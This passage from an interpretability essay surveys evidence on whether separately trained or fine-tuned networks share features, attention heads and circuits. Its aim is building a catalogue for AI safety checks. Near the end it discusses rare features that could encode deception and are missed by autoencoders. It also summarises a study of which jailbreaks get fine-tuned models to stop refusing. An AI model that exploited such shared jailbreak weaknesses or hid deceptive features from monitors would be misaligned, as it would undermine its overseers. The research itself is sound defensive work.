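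The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem. On the toy model, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a rotation that only lined up the covariances could produce most of the recovery. A better test is whether a given feature is active on the same words in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. The rotation greatly improves the match, but a lot of disagreement remains that no single rotation removes.

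Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained on different versions of Pythia had very similar feature directions even without rotation. The average cosine similarity for the closest match was above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Among several thousand random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match would have a similarity of around 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and stayed near them.

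The weights did not match either. In the toy model, McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would bring the weights of two runs closest together. The worst-matching matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, far above McCann's limit of 0.001 for a match. Yet most of these pairs produced almost identical outputs. Many sets of weights must do the same job without being rearrangements of each other, so a catalogue of network parts would work better if it described activations rather than weights.

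### What identical predictions imply

These symmetries explain how similar networks can look different, but not why training should make them similar in the first place. For one class of models, there is a proof that identical predictions require similar representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models whose last step is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

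with the sum running over every possible output y′. In a language model like GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The final layer turns the text into a list of M numbers, f(x), and the model also stores a list of M numbers, g(y), for each token. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score. The rest of the formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

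Suppose that models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for every text. For any two tokens a and b, the ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x) must then be the same in both models. Each model's sum cancels out of its ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

(g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x)

This is one equation about the M numbers in f₁(x), so M different pairs of tokens give M equations. If the columns of the matrix L₁ are the differences g₁(a) − g₁(b) for those pairs, and L₂ holds the same differences for model 2, the equations become

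L₁ᵀ f₁(x) = L₂ᵀ f₂(x)

and, as long as both matrices have an inverse,

f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹ L₂ᵀ

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map converts one model's final layer into the other's for every text. The map may stretch the space as well as rotate it, which makes the agreement looser than the one McCann tested. Even so, we can use A to convert any linear probe for one model's final layer into a probe that gives exactly the same readings in the other.

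L₁ and L₂ have inverses only if the outputs are varied enough, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. If f(x) has two numbers but there are only two possible outputs, the predictions depend only on the part of f(x) that lies along one direction, g(a) − g(b). The part at right angles to that direction has no effect on the predictions, so two models could differ there completely. A model with M numbers in its final layer needs at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a final layer of roughly a thousand numbers.

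The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The proof covers only the final layer, while much interpretability research is about earlier layers. It also requires exactly equal predictions, which no two training runs produce.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can make nearly equal predictions without having similar representations. Suppose an image classifier is almost certain that a picture of a truck shows a truck. The proof above uses the ratio between the probabilities it gives to "ship" and "horse" for that picture, even if both are one in a million. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, weights each output by its probability, so this ratio barely affects it.

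Nielsen and colleagues used this to construct pairs of models that rank the same output first on every input but differ in which classes are neighbours. They then made both models more confident by lengthening the vectors g(y). The KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity of their representations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a linear map converts one into the other.

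Something similar happened with real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity of only 0.55. Their predictions weren't close either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example shows only that equally good models can differ. The final layer also had just two numbers for arranging ten classes, far fewer than in a normal classifier.

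A stricter measure does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares the logarithms of probabilities, so that unlikely outputs count as well. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 1,000, however, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this kind of closeness, because its loss depends only on the probability of the correct output. Two models can both come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss with quite different representations. In small experiments, wider networks nevertheless ended up with more similar representations, which suggests that something besides the loss makes them similar.

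### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper gives three reasons to expect this convergence.

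One reason is that modern networks learn many tasks at once. A representation that works for a hundred tasks also works for any ten of them, but the reverse isn't true, so each added task can shrink the set of adequate representations but never enlarge it. Next-token prediction includes a huge range of tasks, because predicting text can require arithmetic, geography or knowing what a character knows. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives theoretical support for this argument, provided the tasks together cover the underlying variables. For example, a thousand tasks that depend only on colour wouldn't constrain how a network represents shape.

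Another reason is that larger networks have more capacity. If there is a best representation, two small networks may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both learn it. But a large network can also fit the same data in many more ways, and the capacity argument doesn't rule out two large networks learning different ones.

Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to training's tendency to find simple solutions. This tendency arises partly because developers penalise large weights, but also for reasons that apply without a penalty, and they expect it to grow stronger in bigger networks. If they are right, some of the convergence comes from the training method, and a different method could undo it. For example, in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), penalising networks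 for resembling earlier solutions produced quite different networks for the same tasks.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For the best such network,

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] + constant

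where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.3. It is the same for their pictures as for their captions, because pictures and captions correspond one to one with the events. A vision network and a language network would therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Such a table determines a set of vectors except for a rotation and a shift, so the two networks would differ in much the way that McCann's hypothesis describes.

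Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues note that words can't fully convey the experience of a total eclipse, and that it's hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their data share information. Their claim also excludes narrow systems, such as one that only keeps a car in its lane, because a shortcut may serve one task better than a model of the world. The agreement they measured between language and vision models reached 0.16 out of 1, and researchers have since disputed what such scores mean.

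### When harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The argument from many tasks is a version of what Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins called the contravariance principle in 2024. The harder the task, the fewer networks can do it, so any two that succeed are likely to be more alike. Many networks could tell a square from a circle on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories.

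The last step of this reasoning has a gap, because a small set of solutions can still contain two that have nothing in common. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) closes this gap for some networks. For example, the output of the two-unit network from earlier bends at x = 0 and x = 1, where one of its units switches on or off. Any other network with one layer of ReLU units that computes this function needs units that switch at the same two points. If it has only two units, they must be the same two, except for their order and scale. If it has four, it could also contain a pair that cancel each other out, and these could switch anywhere.

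Yamins and Nayebi generalise this to deep networks. If a linear map (plus a constant) converts one network's activations into the other's in two neighbouring layers, then at least a fraction m/d of the individual neurons in the earlier layer must also match, where d is the number of neurons in that layer and m is the smallest number that can do the task equally well. If a task needs at least 300 neurons in a layer of 512, at least 59% of the layer's neurons will have a counterpart. Another of their theorems starts from linear agreement in the last layer and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. This is real progress on the earlier layers, which Nielsen and colleagues had described as an open problem, but it holds only for minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units. It also has exceptions, which have zero probability for randomly chosen weights but not necessarily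 for trained ones.

In transformers, the theorems apply to the hidden units and attention heads inside each block. The residual streams of two models match only up to a linear map, so individual coordinates in one have no counterparts in the other. This fits well with McCann's results and suggests that researchers who want to match single neurons across models should look inside the blocks.

We don't know how close real networks come to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. They leave measuring the ratio to future experiments. In McCann's toy model, two of the eight attention heads made practically no difference when removed. Their weights varied from seed to seed, as expected for parts that the task doesn't constrain.

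### What should recur and what should not

If these arguments are right, separately trained networks should share the features that their data and objective determine, and may differ in the rest. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) comes close to testing this directly, because it varies how tightly a network's internal activity is constrained while keeping the task the same. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each time step, and its output is a weighted sum of them. If the output weights are small, the network's main activity has to be large and follow the required output. If they are large, a small component of the activity is enough to produce the output, and the rest is almost unconstrained. On one task, three networks with small output weights had nearly the same internal dynamics, apart from a rotation, while three with large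 output weights were visibly different. Networks with large output weights also differed more from one another across several tasks.

A single network can contain both kinds of part. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed several distinct internal structures. Yet in most runs, the neurons that produced the theta rhythm worked relatively independently of the others. How similar networks appear also depends on what is compared. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds but their weights more different.

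Training data constrain a network much less tightly than the AES standard constrains a programmer. A network sees only a sample of possible inputs, and its loss is an average, so a mistake on one text in a million barely changes the loss. How strongly training pushes a network to learn a feature therefore depends on how often the feature improves predictions and by how much. A feature for the language of a text helps with nearly every token, while a feature for an obscure chess opening hardly ever helps.

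If two mechanisms give the same answers on all the training data, which one a network learns depends on the random seed or on which is simpler. A model's goals might be an example, as a later section discusses. The prediction is easier to check for ordinary features, where training again from a new seed should reproduce the common ones far more reliably than the rare ones.

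## How much of a network's interior recurs when training is repeated?

A disassembler gives the same output every time it runs on the same file, but a sparse autoencoder can find different features each time it is trained on the same model, because it is itself a network that starts from random weights. If a feature fails to reappear after researchers retrain the language model, the model may have learned something different. If they retrained only the autoencoder, the model was identical both times and only the description of it changed.

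Differences between models limit what a catalogue of network parts could contain, while differences between autoencoders make it harder to look parts up reliably.

### Training the model again

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small language models to find out how much their attention heads recur when training is repeated. The models came in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained each of the two largest configurations, both versions of GPT-2 small, from five different seeds, and each of the other 24 from 50 seeds.

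For each word in a text, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that word and the words before it. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each word. For a text of T words, they form a T × T table. The rows and columns stand for words, so renumbering the heads or rotating the residual stream doesn't change the table. Researchers can therefore compare heads from two models without aligning the models first.

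Bali and colleagues took the cosine similarity of two heads' tables and averaged it over 100 short texts. For each head h in one model, they found the most similar head h′ in the same layer of another model. They then averaged these best matches over all the other models:

stability(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ max similarity(h, h′)

Here N is the number of training runs, the maximum is over the heads h′ in one other model, and the sum is over the N − 1 other models.

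In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Other configurations also had their least stable heads around the middle, and the dip was deeper in models with more layers. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were still at a similar depth.

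Even heads that do quite different things score well above zero, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. In a text of two words, for example, the first word can only attend to itself, so the first row of every head's table is (1, 0). If the second row is (1, 0) in one head and (0, 1) in another, the heads differ completely in the only row that can vary, but their similarity is still 0.5. The fixed first row matters less in longer texts, which may be one reason stability fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words.

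The score of 1.0 in the first layer may also be weaker evidence of recurrence than it looks. Heads in the early and late layers resembled other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle layers were more distinctive. If a layer contains several similar heads, each is easy to match with a head in another model.

How much recurs also depends on the training method. Layers whose heads had larger weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues trained every configuration with and without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay made the heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models. It hardly changed their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Two training methods can therefore produce models that predict text about equally well from the same data but differ in how much recurs.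 This supports the idea that some convergence comes from the training method rather than the task.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar each pair of inputs is in one model's representations, does the same for the other model, and compares the two sets of similarities. CKA scores and head stability are on different scales, so comparing the two numbers gives little evidence. But the result is plausible. Heads add their outputs to the stream, so two models could distribute the same computation differently among their heads and still produce similar totals.

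For individual features, the most direct evidence from retrained models is still McCann's test on Pythia, in which many features disagreed between seeds even after the best rotation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared Google's gemini-embedding-2 with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which differ in much more than their seed. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, for instance so that a search engine can find similar texts.

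Peng and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on each model and looked for pairs of features that were active on the same texts. They found about 11,000 pairs (8% of the features) with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. Some of the shared features are obscure, such as one for mechanical bearings and one for species of milkvetch, a plant. The models may share more features than this, because a second autoencoder of this size trained on the same model would miss many of the first one's features.

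### Training only the autoencoder again

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 96 autoencoders trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of a single GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features. The autoencoder in the opening section penalises activity, but these used TopK, which keeps the 64 most active features and sets the rest to zero. The training data and its order were the same for all 96, so only their starting weights differed.

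A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a feature direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the 95 other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52.2% of the features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the remaining 38% were in between.

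The unstable features were active on 0.18% of words on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and were less often strongly active. They also tended to concern spelling and punctuation rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in a language model's descriptions of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

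Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much these features matter by setting some of them to zero, replacing GPT-2's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measuring how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next word. Unstable features are less active, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still had a much smaller effect than removing the stable ones.

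The directions of unstable features have something in common, which suggests that these features are not just noise. Suppose a model uses 20 directions that all lie in one plane. An autoencoder can describe any point in the plane with two directions, and nearly any two will do. One run might find north and east, and another north-east and north-west. The two runs have no direction in common, although both have found the same plane. In this example, the directions are just similar enough to pass the test for reappearing, because north and north-east have a cosine similarity of 0.71. In a shared space with many dimensions, two sets of directions can be much further apart and fail the test.

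Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 directions in general positions and 20 that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 too, the part of the space that contained one run's unstable features also accounted well for those of other runs. But the effective number of dimensions of this part was 59% to 65% of the stream's width, compared with about 80% for the stable features, so knowing that an unstable feature lies in it doesn't narrow the search very much.

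The share of unstable features reflects the autoencoder as much as GPT-2. Training for longer reduced it, but only to about 8% after 10 billion words and word pieces. Keeping 32 active features instead of 64 lowered it to 5.3%, and keeping 80 raised it to 11.8%. The older kind of autoencoder, which penalizes activity, had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar level of activity, but its reconstructions were worse (explained variance of 0.833 instead of 0.892).

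Knowing whether a feature reappears does help. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, yet the automatic descriptions could still score well, so someone who read only the descriptions might have believed that the network contained meaningful features. Anyone building a catalogue could therefore train several autoencoders and keep the features that appear in most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues built autoencoders this way. After brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

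### Larger dictionaries and more data

The number of features in an autoencoder, often called the size of its dictionary, also affects how many reappear. Peng and colleagues retrained autoencoders of three sizes on the Gemini embeddings with new seeds, and counted matches with the same threshold of 0.7:

| Features in the autoencoder | Features with a match after retraining | Share |
|---|---|---|
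| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that match falls, but their number grows from 470 to almost 18,000. Part of the fall may be because the largest autoencoder could use 64 features per text and the others only 32.

Peng and colleagues have a theory that would explain this pattern. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up a few members of a fixed set of "atomic" features. An autoencoder with room for only m features should then use most of its room for the commonest ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, it will recover an atomic feature i if

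pᵢ ≥ C · (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which feature i occurs, C is a constant, and the sum covers every feature rarer than the m-th most common. A larger dictionary makes the sum smaller, so rarer features qualify. The common features stay in the dictionary, while the additional places go to features that the autoencoder has seen less often and can't determine as precisely.

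The theorem itself guarantees very little. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem covers a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size, which is 128 for a dictionary of 16,384. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the model's representation is exactly the sum of a few features, which nobody has shown for a real model.

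Peng and colleagues tested some of the theory's predictions. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases. In dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, a randomly chosen feature that persisted in all the larger dictionaries was more common than a randomly chosen one that didn't 80% to 92% of the time.

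This roughly fits the prediction, based on the previous section's argument about loss, that common features should recur more reliably than rare ones. But that prediction was about retraining the model, and these experiments retrained only the autoencoder. The milkvetch feature, which turned up in two unrelated models, shows that a rare feature can still recur.

An autoencoder needs much more data to find reproducible features than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B using 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, they reconstructed activations about as well as the reference. But with a variant of TopK, the share of features that matched the reference was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9%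 at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For the older kind of autoencoder, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because Ghosh and colleagues used a stricter test. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it into the reconstruction. A feature counted as matched only if both directions had a similarity of more than 0.7 with the same feature of the reference. Without that threshold, both directions were matched to the same reference feature for 66.6% of the features even at 5 million tokens, but many of those pairs had little in common. In one example, a feature for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

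The true rate of recurrence may be lower still. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both autoencoders (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random weights, which would make matches easier to find.

### Searching for the same circuit again

Researchers who look for circuits have a similar problem, even though they don't train anything. A common search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between a model's components and removes those that make little difference to its output on some task. The connections that remain are the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this search repeatedly on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with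 "D".

They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and added a control group with a natural mixture of words. They ran three searches for each group in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words had different connections from circuits for common words and were usually larger. A researcher might infer that the models copy rare words in a special way.

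Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands of words and found no reliable sign of such specialisation. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even within one band, repeated searches found different circuits that did the same thing. If a model has two routes that can each do a job, the search may remove either one, and a small change in the examples can determine which.

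Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. So two circuits can have different connections either because the model has two mechanisms or because the search has described one mechanism in two ways. Distinguishing these cases requires testing each circuit on the other's examples.

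### Do more capable models agree more?

All these experiments compare parts one at a time, whereas the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes from scores that compare whole representations. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of this increase in similarity comes from how researchers calculate the scores.

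One problem is width. Suppose that two models represent n inputs with completely unrelated random numbers, d₁ per input in one and d₂ in the other. If each number has variance 1, the squared covariances between them add up, on average, to

d₁·d₂ / (n − 1)

This isn't zero, and it grows as the models get wider. CKA depends on these covariances, so wide models can look similar by chance. The tests of the hypothesis used 1,024 captioned pictures, and some of the models had widths up to eight times that number.

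Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models require more comparisons, which creates more chances for a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each picture gets the caption of some other picture. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat the whole calculation many times with different shuffles, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and find the score τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes

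(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, if the raw score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The CKA score correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

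A measure of neighbourhoods held up much better. It compares the ten pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to a given picture with the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption, and counts how many come from the same examples. Chance gives an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

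*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbourhood measure is local and depends only on which examples are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on the numerical similarities. Either change could explain the difference in results.

To separate the two, You and colleagues devised a global measure that ignores distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all 1,024 examples through 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. For each pair of models, they then counted the links that the two trees had in common. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also increased with capability. It ranked the 204 pairs of models in almost the same order as the neighbourhood measure did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

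They then made the two models' distances count as well, by giving each shared link or pair of neighbours the weight

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ (not the τ of the correction for chance) makes the test stricter. With τ = 0.1, a pair whose distances differ by 10% has a weight of 0.39. With τ = 0.01, its weight is less than 0.0001. At τ = 0.1, the neighbourhood score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%, and at τ = 0.01 both were at about 6%. The scores were bound to fall, because a stricter test can only lower the weights. It's more significant that they also rose less and less with capability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples belong together, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

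Their minimum spanning tree is less global than it sounds, because it always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The high correlation between the two measures is therefore not very surprising, and the evidence for global agreement is weaker than for local agreement.

Both papers nevertheless suggest that a catalogue for use across models should record which inputs a part treats as alike, since the exact distances don't carry over. They also give a reason to be careful with Bali and colleagues' finding about the residual stream, which relies on an ordinary CKA score from 100 prompts. Part of the stream's apparent steadiness may be due to chance.

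### What fails to recur

The unstable features in GPT-2 made little difference to its predictions. Bali and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for attention heads. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity increased. In the deeper layers, the heads that recurred least tended to matter more than the other heads in their layer. The correlations were small and noisy, and each came from a single layer of 8 to 16 heads, so the result is tentative.

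Even if it holds, the two findings are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues retrained only the autoencoder, so GPT-2 did the same calculations in all 96 runs. Their unstable features show where different descriptions of one model disagree. These features aren't part of GPT-2's residue in the sense of the opening section, because the study didn't compare GPT-2 with another model. Bali and colleagues compared separately trained models, so their unstable heads are closer to residue in that sense.

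But a head without a counterpart may still do something ordinary. One model might use a single head to find an earlier occurrence of a word, while another divides the job between two. These heads would match poorly even though both models do the same thing. Redundancy could also explain why unstable heads matter more. If a layer has three similar heads, each will easily match a head in another model, and removing one does little damage because the other two do the same work. A head with no substitute is harder to match, and removing it does more damage. This would produce the correlation that Bali and colleagues found even if every model contained the same mechanisms.

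We can't tell from either experiment whether the residue is dangerous, because both measured how well a model predicts ordinary text on average, which can miss a part that is rarely active. If a feature is active on one word in a million, and removing it increases the loss on that word by 5, the average loss increases by only 0.000005. Yet the feature could still determine what the model does in the one situation its developers worry about. Similarly, the function that displays a ransom demand accounts for almost none of a ransomware program's running time.

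The models are also unsuitable for the question. GPT-2 and the models that Bali and colleagues trained are small networks that only learned to predict text. There is little reason to think they have goals of their own or strategies for deception, so we shouldn't expect to find either in the residue.

In the experiments, autoencoders find rare features less reliably than common ones, even when run twice on the same model, which suggests a difficulty for a safety catalogue. If the catalogue lacked a feature for some rare kind of deception, that would be weak evidence that other models lack it, because the autoencoder might have failed to find it.

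## Which parts of neural networks are copied rather than learned again?

The opening section relied on the fact that separately trained networks contain no copies of one another's parts, but many models in use did not come from separate training runs. Pretraining is very expensive, so a developer usually does it once and makes several models from the result. A chatbot and a coding assistant with the same base model share its weights much as two statically linked programs share a library.

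### What fine-tuning copies

Fine-tuning starts from a duplicate of the base model's weights. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, although most usually change only a little. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the duplicate and trains a small addition to it. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W + B·A

where W stays fixed and training adjusts only B and A. Suppose that W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. Anyone who removes the adapter gets the base model back exactly.

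Developers also reuse whole networks as components. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, contains a language model that also processes prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-8 adapter for this language model and put the fine-tuned version into Qwen-Image. The generator still worked, although nobody had retrained the rest of it.

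Copying lets researchers match the parts of two networks without first aligning them, a step McCann needed for the Pythia models. A fine-tuned model inherits the numbering of its units and the rotation of its residual stream from the base model, and further training is unlikely to change them. Researchers can therefore look for a feature of the base model in the same direction in the fine-tuned one.

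### Do the base model's features survive?

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an autoencoder trained on a base model also works on the chat model made from it. For a middle layer of Mistral-7B, they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The base model's autoencoder did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though it used more active features. It failed on under 1% of activations, which were unusually large and mostly occurred at the start of a text or at line breaks. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed these failures, whereas training an autoencoder from scratch had taken 800 million.

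The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights much more than usual. So models with a common base may not share features after heavy fine-tuning. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) similarly reports that, after fine-tuning, the features of small models of English and program code matched less well than one would expect from two similar models trained separately on the same data.

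In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more precisely on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When they switched from ordinary text to conversations, the base autoencoder left about 5% more variance unexplained, even though the activations still came from the base model. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The new kind of text therefore caused more of the loss than the new weights did.

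Depth may matter too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers Dream-7B, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked words. Autoencoders trained on its base version also worked on the fine-tuned version at five layers between the 1st and the 23rd, but did noticeably worse at the 27th, the deepest tested.

Autoencoders can even tolerate considerable damage to a copy. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the intact model. This rose to only 2.4% when a careful pruning method removed half of the model's weights, and to 7.7% when the half with the smallest values was removed instead.

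An autoencoder that transfers well between two models may still describe both poorly. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that inserting the base autoencoder's reconstruction into Gemma 2 2B caused similarly large increases in prediction loss, 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

Even when features survive fine-tuning, the model may use them differently. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, where base and chat activations differed most. The autoencoder reconstructed the chat activations fairly well on these tokens, but the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. When the researchers listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in each version of Gemma 2 2B, only five were on both lists. The chat model had apparently learned to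 refuse by using existing features in new situations. A signature from the base model would still find these features in the chat model, but its label could be wrong about when they are active, much as FLIRT gives a repaired function the same name as the faulty one.

### Weaknesses that come from one pretraining run

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether fine-tuned models also inherit their base model's weaknesses. They started from 75 base models with a billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 harmful requests 20 times, and an automatic judge recorded how often it failed to refuse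 each one. The researchers then calculated how strongly these failure rates correlated between each pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per request.

Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and 0.779 when the data also differed. Changing the seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages fell in the same order for all 25 collections.

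A correlation of 0.779 is still high, but it isn't good evidence that unrelated pretraining runs converge on the same weaknesses. All 150 models had learned to refuse from the same safety data, and some requests are harder than others for almost any model to refuse.

Pretraining a model again with the same seed doesn't produce a copy. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with identical starting weights and data order. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding, and these differences can grow over a long run. Models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to that for a shared run. In a separate test, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect. So two models built on the same base agree because they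 contain the same trained weights.

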